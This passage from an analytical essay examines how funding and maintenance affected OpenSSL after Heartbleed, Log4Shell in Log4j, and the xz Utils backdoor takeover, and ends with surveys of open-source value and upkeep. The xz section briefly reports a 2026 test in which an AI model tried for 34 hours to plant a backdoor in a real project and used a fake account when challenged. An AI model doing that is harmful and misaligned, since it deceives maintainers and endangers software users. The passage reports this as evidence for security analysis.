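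Google's fork, BoringSSL, had different aims. Google already maintained more than 70 of its own changes to OpenSSL, and its engineer Adam Langley had started tidying them up before Heartbleed became public. In ImperialViolet's *BoringSSL* (2014), he explained that carrying those changes across Android, Chrome and other products had become too much work. Google would not promise to keep BoringSSL's interfaces stable for outside programmers, and Langley said it was not meant to replace OpenSSL as an open-source project. Google (2019) describes it as "designed to meet Google's needs".

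Google therefore had enough at stake to pay for better code, as Olson's theory predicts of a very large user. But much of the code it paid for was fitted to its own products, and a small company could copy that code only by accepting that it might change without warning. Other users still benefited, because Langley promised to keep sending bug fixes to OpenSSL, released some of Google's code under a licence that LibreSSL could use, and said that Google would go on funding shared work. But with three versions, three teams now had to maintain similar code.

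### What OpenSSL did with the money

Most of the new money came through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund the Linux Foundation started in response to Heartbleed. It paid Henson and another long-standing developer, Andy Polyakov, to work on OpenSSL full time. OpenSSL used donations and commercial income to employ two more. Marquess told Krebs on Security (2015) that all four were doing "just what needs to be done", rather than work that brought in revenue. According to the Linux Foundation, the fund also paid for the team's first meeting in 15 years. At the meeting, the developers drafted a release plan, a code style guide and a security policy. From July 2014, a core team member had to approve every change.

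Walden tested whether these efforts altered the project's course. He fitted a straight line to each monthly measure before a cutoff date and another line after it, using the equation

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

Here y is the measure, t is the month, c is the cutoff, and D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. The number τ is the sudden jump at the cutoff, β₁ is the earlier trend, and β₂ is the change in that trend. The term ε is whatever the lines don't fit. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued if nothing had happened at the cutoff.

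For project activity, the cutoff was April 2014, with 50 months on each side. For the code itself, Walden used February 2015, when the big clean-up began, with 25 months on each side. These are the levels just before and just after each cutoff:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per month | 46 | 169 |
| Different authors per month | 7 | 21 |
| Size of the code, in statements | 113,341 | 101,081 |
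| Deepest nesting of code blocks | 13 levels | 7 levels |
| Style inconsistency score | 57 | 4 |

OpenSSL's unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of a program, increased from 42 at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in 2019. Published vulnerabilities also rose, from an average of four a year before 2014 to about 30 a year in 2014–16, and then fell to about seven a year. Only five of the 91 vulnerabilities from the peak years were in code written after Heartbleed. Walden reasonably takes the peak as a sign of health, because people were finally looking for old errors. He also warns that a project may have few known vulnerabilities because nobody is looking for them. The later fall therefore doesn't prove by itself that OpenSSL had become safer.

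The numbers leave little doubt that OpenSSL changed sharply, but some are more relevant to security than others. The style score dropped suddenly in February 2015 because the developers reformatted all the code that month. Walden first picked that month by looking at the graphs, so a large change there is unsurprising, although the project's own records confirm the date. Of the 554 people who contributed after Heartbleed, 331 made only one change. OpenSSL had also moved its development to GitHub, which makes outside contributions easier.

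Walden's design can't separate the effect of funding from the effects of the publicity, volunteers, new rules and competition from forks that Heartbleed also set off, because they all arrived within months of one another. An external tool helped too. In all 16 vulnerability reports that named a discovery method, the method was fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. Nine of the 16 came from a free service that Google runs for open-source projects. The audit that the Core Infrastructure Initiative paid for found several possible bugs in 2016, but its team is credited with finding only one published vulnerability. Walden planned to compare OpenSSL with GnuTLS and BoringSSL, but this study has no comparison group and only one interview.

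### How OpenSSL is funded and run now

Since 2024, two organisations with equal authority have run OpenSSL. OpenSSL's *New Governance Structure and New Projects under the Mission* (2024) assigns non-commercial users mainly to a Foundation and commercial users to a Corporation. Gifts from seven sponsors, including Bloomberg, Microsoft and Mercedes-Benz, helped the Foundation hire more staff (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024). Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, paid for another audit.

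The Corporation relies entirely on support contracts for its income. In its report for 2025, the OpenSSL Corporation (2026) said it had nearly broken even without donations or sponsorship. It had 21 staff, and 86 percent of its customers renewed. Marquess's foundation also sold support in 2014, but the income from support now pays for shared work as well. According to OpenSSL's statistics for 2025, the Foundation did 39 percent of code reviews, the Corporation did 33 percent, and unaffiliated individuals did about 2 percent.

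*The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography* (Kehrer and Gaynor, 2026) argues that OpenSSL has got worse despite this money. Kehrer and Gaynor maintain a Python encryption library that has depended on OpenSSL for 12 years. They say review and testing improved in the years just after Heartbleed, but they found OpenSSL 3, a redesign released in 2021, slower and more complicated. Loading one common type of key took five to eight times as long as before at first, and still takes three times as long. They reject underfunding as the cause, because the two OpenSSL organisations employ more engineers than work full time on either LibreSSL or BoringSSL.

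The staffing comparison is imperfect, since OpenSSL supports a wider range of users than BoringSSL does. But one of their examples is hard to blame on a lack of staff or tools. OpenSSL 3.0.4 contained a critical memory error that affected only certain processors. The project's automatic tests crashed whenever they ran on one of those processors. The developers were used to tests failing at random, apparently dismissed the crashes as more of the same, and released the version with the error.

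## Log4Shell: the case of Log4j

Log4j is a logging library, which programs written in Java use to keep a record of what they do. When a customer logs in or a payment fails, the program passes Log4j a line of text, and Log4j adds the time and writes the line to a file that engineers can search later. Much of this text comes from outsiders. The record of a failed login, for example, often includes whatever the visitor typed. By December 2021, almost 7,000 open-source projects and a great deal of commercial software depended on Log4j.

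### How a log entry could run code

Log4j 2, which replaced an older version in 2014, fills in placeholders that its developers call lookups. For example, an engineer setting up a log can write a placeholder for the current user account, and Log4j inserts the account's name. In July 2013 the programmer Woonsan Ko wanted a separate log file for each web application on a server. The information needed to sort the entries was available through JNDI (the Java Naming and Directory Interface), Java's standard way of fetching data and objects by name, but Log4j had no lookup for it. Ralph Goers (2013), who had created Log4j 2, replied on the mailing list that adding one "should be easy to do". Ko's formal request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support* (Apache Software Foundation), described the lookup as a convenience for the configuration file, which a server's own engineers write. The team reviewed Ko's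 code and accepted it a day later.

JNDI can also fetch things from other computers, including code that the server then runs. Karwasz, who became the project's chair in 2024, explains in *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?* that this was dangerous because Log4j put the logged text into the line before looking for placeholders, so it also acted on placeholders that outsiders had typed. Somebody could enter one in a login box and make the server download and run a program from a computer they controlled.

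A user named Löser noticed part of this in November 2014. In *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*, he complained that Log4j was changing text he only wanted to record, and suggested a switch that would leave lookups off by default. He presented this as a compatibility problem, not a security one. The maintainers classed the behaviour as a feature and added a switch, but left lookups on. A later ticket, assigned to the maintainer Carter Kozak, reported that a search of GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow had found no sign of anyone using lookups in messages. Volkan Yazıcı, another maintainer, tweeted in December 2021 that the team disliked the feature but had kept it so that old programs would still work.

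### From private report to public fix

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, privately reported the flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives the most detailed account of the next few weeks. The developers posted proposed fixes on 29 and 30 November and merged the main one on 5 December. They worked in public, as usual, so anyone could study the fix before users could install it.

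On 9 December Chen warned them that people were discussing the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, where a Chinese security company had posted a partly blacked-out picture of a working attack. Apache hurried out a fixed version the next day. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Researchers who now turned their attention to Log4j soon found more flaws, and many users had to update again and again:

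| Fixed version | Flaw published | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | Run code by getting Log4j to record a line of text |
| 2.16.0 | 14 December | Run code in another way |
| 2.17.0 | 18 December | Put a server out of action |
| 2.17.1 | 28 December | Run code after changing the logging configuration file |

The first fix took 15 days from report to release. Karwasz lists several things that slowed releases, including unreliable tests, a website that took hours to rebuild and a complicated release procedure, all examples of maintenance that had not been done. In September 2023, 30 to 40 percent of test runs still failed for no reason. A year later, after German public funding let three maintainers concentrate on Log4j, 8 percent did. The project also plans to develop the next such fix in private at first, which would need little money and would cut the time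 the fix is publicly visible before release from nine days to one.

### Volunteers with three sponsors

Before the disclosure, the Apache Software Foundation's *Log4j Support* page stated that Apache employed nobody to develop its projects and that nobody directly paid the people with authority to change Log4j for that work. In *Become a sponsor to Ralph Goers*, Goers writes that he has a full-time job as a software architect and works on Log4j in his spare time, typically on "those issues that are of most interest to me". Volunteers can reasonably choose their work this way, but it would seldom lead them to re-examine an old feature that hardly anybody used.

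Goers, the developer who patched the flaw, had three sponsors on GitHub the day before, according to the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's *Professional maintainers*. He had 14 within a day, according to christine.website's *"Open Source" is Broken*, and 58 when iTnews published *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation*. Most of the 58 were individuals. If each had chosen the highest tier now listed on his page, $50 a month, he would have received $34,800 a year, about a tenth of what Valsorda thought such developers could earn at a large company. Publicity brought in many small donations, as it had for OpenSSL, but most of Goers's sponsors later stopped giving. His page now lists 12 current sponsors and 109 past ones.

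Log4j's maintainers disagree about whether more money would have helped. In *Become a sponsor to Matt Sicker*, Sicker says that somebody might have discovered the flaw much sooner with enough sponsorship for deeper security audits. In The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, Christian Grobmeier says that a better-funded team would not necessarily have caught it, and that he would rather see more of Log4j's users help develop it. Neither was neutral, since Sicker was asking for sponsors and Grobmeier was defending Apache's volunteer model.

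Grobmeier later put more weight on training. In GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, he says that if a security course he took had existed five years earlier, "maybe Log4Shell wouldn't be here today". GitHub runs the course and was promoting it. He also recalls that when somebody offered to pay team members, many declined because of tax complications or their existing jobs. OpenSSL had a similar problem in 2014, when it had signed contracts but had nobody free to carry them out.

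### The Review Board's inquiry

President Biden had ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 to investigate major computer security incidents, much as other boards investigate plane crashes. Log4Shell was its first case. Its members, from government and industry, had to rely on voluntary cooperation. They consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals over 90 days and published their report in July 2022.

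The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. Yet the Board knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure, and found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. That finding is tentative, because many organisations kept no record of attacks through Log4j and few had any duty to report them.

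The Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 "could have identified the unintended functionality" if the reviewer had enough experience with the security implications of JNDI. It added that the volunteers lacked the resources for such a review. Apache's developers told the Board that an extensive audit might have found the flaw but automated testing would not have. According to SC Media's *Apache head*, Apache's president, David Nalley, also told a Senate committee that automated tools would not have found it, and said that contributors had missed it despite years of checking.

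In *CSRB's Opus One*, Kamp thought the Board had avoided the hardest question. Unlike Heartbleed, which was a slip, the Log4j vulnerability came from a feature that somebody had added deliberately and that, in his view, worked exactly as intended. The Board lists four public warnings about JNDI and related techniques between 2015 and 2019, but Kamp complains that it never asks why nobody reconsidered the feature after them. He wanted Log4j's documentation to warn prominently against logging text from hostile sources, and projects to revisit old design decisions regularly.

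Kamp somewhat overstates his case, since the Board did ask whether a review could have caught the problem when Ko's code arrived. Ko had also asked for JNDI lookups in the configuration file, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to let strangers use them. But Löser's complaint supports Kamp's main point, because it gave the maintainers a chance to reconsider lookups in messages, and they made them optional but left them on by default. Changing that default would have cost little money, but someone had to see the danger and be willing to break a few old programs.

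### Would a $100,000 review have prevented it?

At a Senate hearing in February 2022, Senator Alex Padilla asked whether large companies were free riding on open-source developers, as Healthcare Dive reported. Brian Behlendorf, a founder of the Apache web server project, had taken over the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, about two months before Log4Shell. A year after the disclosure, he argued that an independent review would likely have caught the flaws and cost no more than $100,000. Anyone could have commissioned one at any time, but "no single company or individual stood up to fund that work", which he called a market failure.

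He didn't think Log4j's contributors were all unpaid, since technology firms employ many open-source developers and may let them work on such projects. He thought the problem was how they spent that time. Employers want bugs fixed and features added, and developers often have to fight their managers for time to write extra tests or remove rarely used features. The JNDI code was one of those features. Ko needed it and supplied it almost at once, but nobody had a similar reason to check it later.

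Some researchers already had the skills to find Log4Shell. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh showed how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code. Muñoz reported one of the further Log4j flaws after Log4Shell was disclosed. Newcomers found those flaws quickly, which also suggests that a paid reviewer would have had a fair chance of finding Log4Shell.

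The benefit of a review would have depended on its date, though. In 2013 the 2016 attack was not yet public, and Kamp knew of no general design principle that would have ruled the feature out. A reviewer in 2017 could have tested Log4j against a published attack, but by then a great many programs included it. The Board notes that users would have had to respond in much the same way whenever somebody found the flaw in a released version. A later review could have given attackers several fewer years to exploit the flaw, but it would have avoided much less of the clean-up than a review in 2013.

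Somebody would also have had to choose Log4j for a security review. In September 2021, ten weeks before Chen's report, *Google Supports Open Source Technology Improvement Fund* (Trychon, 2021) announced that Google would pay for reviews of eight projects. The fund's advisers had drawn up a shortlist of 25, based, according to The Daily Swig, on OpenSSF's criticality scores and two sets of academic research. The eight included SLF4J, a Java component that passes messages to whichever logging library a program uses, but not Log4j. The reviewers found three minor issues in SLF4J and, Montazery reports, none of the message processing that had made Log4j dangerous.

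OpenSSF's working group on critical projects had not listed Log4j either. On 11 December, two days after the flaw became public, *Proposal* (Wheeler, 2021) suggested adding it. Wheeler noted that a Harvard census of widely used components had put two other logging libraries, SLF4J and logback, at the top. Log4j ranked 252nd among all components by downloads in the autumn of 2021.

Behlendorf proposed reviewing 100 projects a year at $100,000 each and spending as much again on repairs, for a total of $20 million. (OpenSSF's Mobilization Plan makes the wider case for such spending.) A list of the 100 most downloaded components would have missed Log4j, which ranked 252nd. Covering the first 252 at the same price would have cost $50.4 million. If an hour of staff time costs $50, the federal department's 33,000 hours of work on Log4Shell cost $1.65 million, and similar bills at 31 organisations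 would exceed the cost of the larger programme. But only a review before the 2014 release would have spared them most of that work.

The $100,000 figure is therefore what it would cost to check Log4j if someone already knew to check it. Google was willing to fund the public good, but its money went to a related library, which suggests that poor information was as much of an obstacle as free riding. Kamp's alternative is to fund developers without choosing libraries. Each month, he would select one promising developer to receive $10,000 a month for five years, with no conditions. The grants would eventually cost $7.2 million a year, and the developers might still never look at an old logging feature.

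### Users who did not install the fix

After Apache released the fix, users could install it for free, but many did not. Shared code goes unreviewed partly because each user can wait for another to pay for a review, but a company can't protect its own servers by waiting for others to update. The company gets most of the benefit of its own update, though some of the harm from an attack falls on others, such as customers whose data an intruder steals, so it may still take less care than it should. More money for Log4j's maintainers would do little to change that.

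The share of Log4j downloads that are vulnerable has fallen slowly. More than a month after the patches, it was about 30 percent, according to Nalley's figures in Security Management's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*. Karwasz put it at 20 percent after three years. For 2025, Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) counted nearly 300 million Log4j downloads, about 13 percent of them vulnerable. The share was 29 percent in India and 28 percent in China, compared with 9 percent in the United States. Sonatype later put the year's vulnerable downloads at 42 million.

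These figures don't show how many vulnerable copies are running. An automated system may download the same file hundreds of times, while a server untouched since 2020 doesn't appear in them. Sonatype also sells tools for managing dependencies, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

Many companies did not know they had Log4j, because it had arrived inside other software. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that coped best already knew where they used it. Some governments were encouraging suppliers to publish lists of the components in their products, but none of the groups the Board asked had found Log4j using such a list. Sonatype adds that product managers are rewarded for new features and that often nobody is responsible for updating a component once it works. The problem extends well beyond Log4j, since about 95 percent of the vulnerable components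 that developers downloaded already had a safer version.

Pressure on users may have worked better than appeals. In January 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from the flaw. The Board heard anecdotal reports that this warning led many companies to act.

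## The xz backdoor: the case of xz Utils

xz Utils compresses files so that they take up less disk space and download faster. Lasse Collin, with some help, designed its file format between 2005 and 2008. It shrinks files to about 70 percent of the size that the older program gzip achieves, and Linux developers came to use it widely, including for the kernel itself. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two Linux distributions (versions of the operating system that come with thousands of ready-made programs). Collin maintained xz Utils without pay, and it seldom needed much work.

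### How a compression library reached the login service

Administrators log in to remote servers through a protocol called SSH, which Linux servers usually handle with a program called OpenSSH. OpenSSH itself does not use xz, but the Linux distributions Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modified their copies to notify systemd, the program that starts and stops a computer's services, when OpenSSH was ready for logins. They did this with systemd's library, which loaded liblzma, the part of xz Utils that other programs use. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS did not make this change, so the backdoor could not reach their login services.

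xz, a hobby project for compressing files, therefore ran inside OpenSSH, the program that controls who can log in to a server, although neither Collin nor OpenSSH's developers had arranged this. Anyone choosing projects for a security review by their purpose would probably have skipped xz.

The backdoor let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. The attacker hid most of it among the compressor's test files, which nobody expects to be able to read. The script that activated it was only in the release packages that distributions download, not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) gives the backdoor's severity rating as 10.0, the top of the scale.

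### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

Russ Cox, who led development of the Go programming language, reconstructed the takeover in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. More followed. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" complained on the list that patches sat there for years, although Collin had already merged four of Tan's. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that "my resources are too limited" and that something had to change.

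Kumar answered that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. On 8 June Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited mostly due to longterm mental health issues", and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Two weeks later Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health and suggested that he hand over maintenance of either the Java version or the main one. By the end of June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

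The attacker probably controlled Kumar, Ens and several similar accounts. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that the accounts using Proton Mail had encryption keys created on the day of their first messages or a few days earlier. This suggests the accounts were new but doesn't prove it, because users can replace their keys. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined the project's code changes, mailing list and GitHub activity and found similar patterns across accounts, but no direct link between them. Many people suspect a government, but nobody has publicly confirmed who Tan was.

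By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. Cox dates Tan's first release to March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux date it to December 2022. Tan also created, and so owned, the project's new home on GitHub. In March 2023 Tan redirected the xz bug reports from Google's free fuzz-testing service, which had helped OpenSSL, so warnings from a safeguard that Google funded and all users shared now went to the attacker. That June a "Hans Jansen" contributed a small speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on, and Collin himself reworked the code before Tan merged it.

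### The releases of 2024 and their discovery

Tan released version 5.6.0, the first with the backdoor, on 24 February 2024. A tool that checks how programs use memory soon reported errors in that version on Red Hat's systems. Tan gave a false explanation for them and on 9 March released version 5.6.1, which removed the errors. Tan and Jansen also pressed distributions to adopt the new versions.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had run into similar errors in late February. He recalls that he didn't have time to investigate, so he suppressed the warning and hoped the next version would fix it (The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln*, 2024). Some weeks later, he was measuring tiny differences in PostgreSQL's speed on an otherwise idle computer when he saw the login service using far more processor time than it should.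 Logins were taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to liblzma, alerted Debian on 28 March and went public the next day in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), where he noted that he was not a security researcher.

Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. It had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux, such as the Fedora 40 beta. In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier (2024) estimated that it was weeks away from reaching the main Debian and Red Hat versions, and thought similar operations had probably succeeded before.

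Another developer nearly defeated the attack without knowing about it. On 29 February this developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, to reduce dependencies, and systemd's team merged the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would have had no route into OpenSSH. Freund suspects that this prospect rushed the attacker into releasing code that was still slow, and the slowness led him to notice it. He concludes that preventive security work is worthwhile even when nobody has a particular threat in mind. This work was on systemd, so a grant to xz would not have paid for it.

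### The labour that users had not paid for

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were mistakes that went unnoticed for years. Somebody planted the xz flaw deliberately, and it lasted 33 days after release. Cox classes Heartbleed and Log4Shell as vulnerabilities and xz as an attack. Neglect left existing errors in OpenSSL and Log4j undiscovered, but in xz it gave a stranger a reason to offer help and Collin a reason to accept.

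Much of Tan's help was real. Przymus and Durieux sorted Tan's changes line by line and found that documentation and translations made up the largest part. Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, announced releases, answered users' questions, and did most of the project's routine maintenance in 2023. Only eight changes contained malicious code. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects. Not all of the help was valuable, since Przymus and Durieux suspect Tan produced the translations by machine or copied them.

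Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), estimates that two years of a competent engineer's time cost the attacker less than $1 million, and the backdoor perhaps another million. A secret way into most of the world's Linux servers could have been worth billions. The attacker therefore had enough to gain from xz to pay for its upkeep alone, which no ordinary user did. In this respect Tan resembled the large user in Olson's theory, but provided the shared good only temporarily, to gain control of the project.

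It is harder to say how much maintenance xz lacked. Collin admitted to a backlog of unanswered emails, and Przymus and Durieux describe the project as stagnant before Tan arrived, but Cox considers the software stable and in little need of attention. The project was short of people, but some of the loudest demands for faster work came from accounts that the attacker seems to have invented. Complaints about slow releases and other usual signs of neglect are therefore less reliable evidence here than they were for OpenSSL.

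### Whether pay would have prevented the takeover

Cox argues that underfunding enabled the attack as much as any technical detail did, and that a fairly small investment in xz could have prevented it. He doesn't say what the investment would have bought. The obvious use is a salary for Collin, which could have given him more time for xz. A maintainer who answers to an employer may also find it easier to ignore criticism from strangers. But Collin said his health was the main limit on what he could do. Money could not have removed that limit, though it might have paid for someone to stand in for him.

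In mid-2022, Jia Tan would have been the natural choice for that job. Sonar's *xz utils hack* presents the case for paying maintainers made by Tidelift, a company that pays them with money from business customers. Tidelift pays for specific security tasks and picks projects by how many of its customers use them, so in principle the money could reach an obscure library. It also pays a project's existing maintainers because it believes this builds trust, but at xz in 2023 that would have sent much of the money to the attacker.

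Tidelift has a commercial interest in the argument, but it concedes that a monthly cheque to Collin might not have stopped the attack, and that its programme didn't cover software written in C, as xz is. Its most relevant service may be looking for a successor when a maintainer wants to leave. It searches among people it already knows, as it did for the JavaScript package minimist. Collin had no such help when Kumar and Ens began writing.

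Paying someone doesn't verify their identity. An employer can ask for a passport and a bank account, which people on a mailing list can't, but a patient attacker may get past those checks too. *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways* (Zorz, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who infiltrate companies as well as targeting their developers. Maintainers have also been targeted with offers of paid work. *Be alert* (Harvey, 2026) warned maintainers of the programming language Rust about people who invite them to video calls about a job or contract and then get them to install malicious software. The techniques match North Korea's, according to *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls* (Kovacs, 2026). Maintainers who badly need income may be more likely to take such a call, which is an argument for paying them, but more money in open source also makes a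 fake offer more believable.

Well-funded organisations did not reliably do better. Fedora's pre-release versions included the backdoor, even though Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, sponsors the project. Cox also recalls that in 2012 attackers broke into Juniper Networks, a network equipment company, and changed its private code so that they could decrypt customers' traffic.

Freund's discovery is mixed evidence for the value of pay. Microsoft employed him, and part of his job was open-source work, so he had the time and equipment to notice half a second of unexplained delay. He also credits his experience with databases, libraries and the Linux kernel. But nobody was paying him to check xz or OpenSSH, and when he first saw something wrong he was too busy to pursue it. He doubts he would have found the backdoor in March if the February errors hadn't already made him suspicious. His case supports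 giving skilled engineers time to investigate oddities more than it supports grants to particular libraries, though a funder couldn't count on the same luck again.

### What a second reviewer could have caught

Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, advise projects to have a second developer review every change, even a maintainer's. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* goes further and proposes libraries of components that several parties have reviewed, so that one maintainer's approval is not enough. Either rule would have made Tan's work harder but might not have stopped the attack, because xz already had two maintainers, Tan and Collin. Collin worked on many of the changes in early 2024. Cox notes that one change from that period, which disabled a security feature through a tiny typing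 error, lists Collin as the committer, and thinks he probably overlooked the error.

Requiring two approvals also does little if one person controls both accounts. The attacker seems to have run several identities at once, so "Hans Jansen" could have approved what "Jia Tan" wrote. Ginn and Arasaratnam therefore suggest asking whether anyone has met a maintainer at an event or in a working group. The script that activated the backdoor was also missing from the repository, so a reviewer would have needed to compare the release packages with the public code to find it. Cox recommends making this comparison routine by having others rebuild software from its source and check that the result is identical.

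Such checks take skilled time, which money can buy, and the bill for the most exposed libraries need not be enormous. Freund reckons that OpenSSH depended on about ten projects in all. If an independent reviewer cost $100,000 a year, one for each project would cost $1 million a year, about half of what Cox estimates the whole attack cost. But other important services have their own dependencies, and someone would first have to notice that a login service was loading a compression library.

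Kamp, who wants companies and governments to send maintainers monthly cheques, doesn't expect payment to solve the problem either. In ACM Queue's *Lasse is not available at this time. Please leave a message* (2024), he calls it political, with no simple or purely technical solution, because it depends on trust. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund expressed a similar view and expected more incidents of this kind, in a statement that Manojlovic (2024) forwarded to a mailing list in *xz incident shows the need for structural change*.

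### Other takeover attempts

Some attackers have needed far less time. In 2018 somebody offered to maintain event-stream, a JavaScript package, took over from its author, and added code that stole bitcoin from users of one app.

Two weeks after Freund's disclosure, Ginn and Arasaratnam reported that the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders requested urgent security updates without giving details, and asked to become maintainers of a popular project they had done little for. The foundation refused, and found the same pattern at two projects it doesn't host. Ginn and Arasaratnam call good support for maintainers the main deterrent to such attacks. They have an interest in this claim because both led foundations that provide such support, but the case illustrates their point, since the emails reached a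 council with security policies instead of one tired volunteer. The attempt was also much cruder than Tan's, so the refusal is little evidence of how the council would have treated someone who had done good work for a year.

Rude demands alone are a poor warning sign. Freund says maintainers get guilt-inducing messages all the time and should watch for pressure to give up control. Useful work may also become a weaker sign of good faith if, as Przymus and Durieux expect, language models make convincing contributions easier to produce. In a 2026 test, an AI model spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor in a real open-source project and used a fake account when challenged, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

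### Support for xz since the attack

Collin had to check almost three years of Tan's changes. He published clean versions on 29 May 2024, two months after the disclosure (Collin 2024, *xz backdoor*). Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who took part in the project after the attack, only five of whom had been active in the months before it. They found xz busier than it had been before Tan arrived. Many of the newcomers may not have stayed, as happened at OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

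The project also gained a second main maintainer, who had long contributed to both Gentoo and xz. This person might not have agreed to take the job in 2022, but Collin could have asked someone with a known history when he was looking for help. Money came more slowly than volunteers. Collin opened a donation account in January 2025, almost ten months after the disclosure, and he can't accept donations from people in Finland because of a Finnish law on collecting money.

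## Surveys and measurements of use, pay and neglect

OpenSSL, Log4j and xz became famous because of security failures, so these three cases can't show how common neglect is among the many thousands of components that nobody writes about. To find out, researchers have estimated what shared code is worth, ranked its components, measured how long repairs take, and asked maintainers and companies about money.

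### What it would cost to replace the code

The largest number in the debate, $8.8 trillion, comes from Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper that the Linux Foundation sponsored. The paper first estimates that rewriting all widely used open-source code once would cost $4.15 billion, using a standard formula called COCOMO II to convert the number of lines in each package into programmers' time and then into wages. Hoffmann and colleagues then multiply each package's cost by the number of companies that use it, as if every company had to write its own copy. This total is about 2,100 times the first because so many companies use the same packages. According to The Decoder's *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, they counted users with one dataset on code inside companies' products and another on code in their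 websites.

If free code disappeared, companies would not all write their own copies. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that other firms would write replacements and sell them. The working paper's appendix estimates the cost in that case at $177 million. Whitacre worked at the time for Sentry, a software company that campaigns for firms to pay maintainers, so the number he disputed would have suited his employer. But $177 million looks too low, since it is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the code once, and a seller with no free competitor could charge well above cost.

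These figures estimate the value of having the code at all, not what one more dollar of maintenance would add, so they don't measure underfunding. They also leave out most maintenance. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) notes that COCOMO doesn't account for a program's history or upkeep. A valuation based on line count would have fallen when LibreSSL's developers cleaned up their copy of OpenSSL's code by deleting almost a quarter of it.

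### How few packages and people matter most

The Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers have also taken censuses of the components most common in companies' software. In one dataset from the second census, published in 2022, 136 developers wrote more than 80 percent of the lines added to the 50 most used packages. The third census, which the Linux Foundation produced with OpenSSF and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science, covers the most common application libraries. These counts show how much depends on a few people, but they don't measure whether those people are keeping up with the work.

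Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, come closer to measuring upkeep. They studied 718,750 packages on PyPI, the site from which Python programmers download libraries. Each package got a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on its activity over the previous 90 days. They then calculated

impact = change in a package's score × number of packages that rely on it

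The second number includes the package itself and everything that depends on it indirectly. Tsakpinis and colleagues calculated the effect of raising every score to 10 and of lowering every score to 0. In both cases, 730 packages accounted for at least 80 percent of the total effect. They compared these packages with the ones that three existing schemes support. Tidelift pays maintainers with its customers' money, Ecosyste.ms runs funds for widely reused projects, and GitHub Sponsors lets anyone donate.

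| Packages | Number | Share of possible improvement | Share of possible decline | With a single maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest impact in the model | 730 | 80% | 82% | 43% |
| Tidelift | 277 | 23% | 39% | 36% |
| Ecosyste.ms | 97 | 26% | 38% | 24% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 28% | 37% | 26% |

Ecosyste.ms covered about as much of the possible improvement with 97 packages as GitHub Sponsors did with more than 20,000. All three schemes covered a larger share of the possible decline than of the possible improvement, so the packages they support already scored better than average. Support may have kept those packages active, or the schemes may have chosen projects that were already active.

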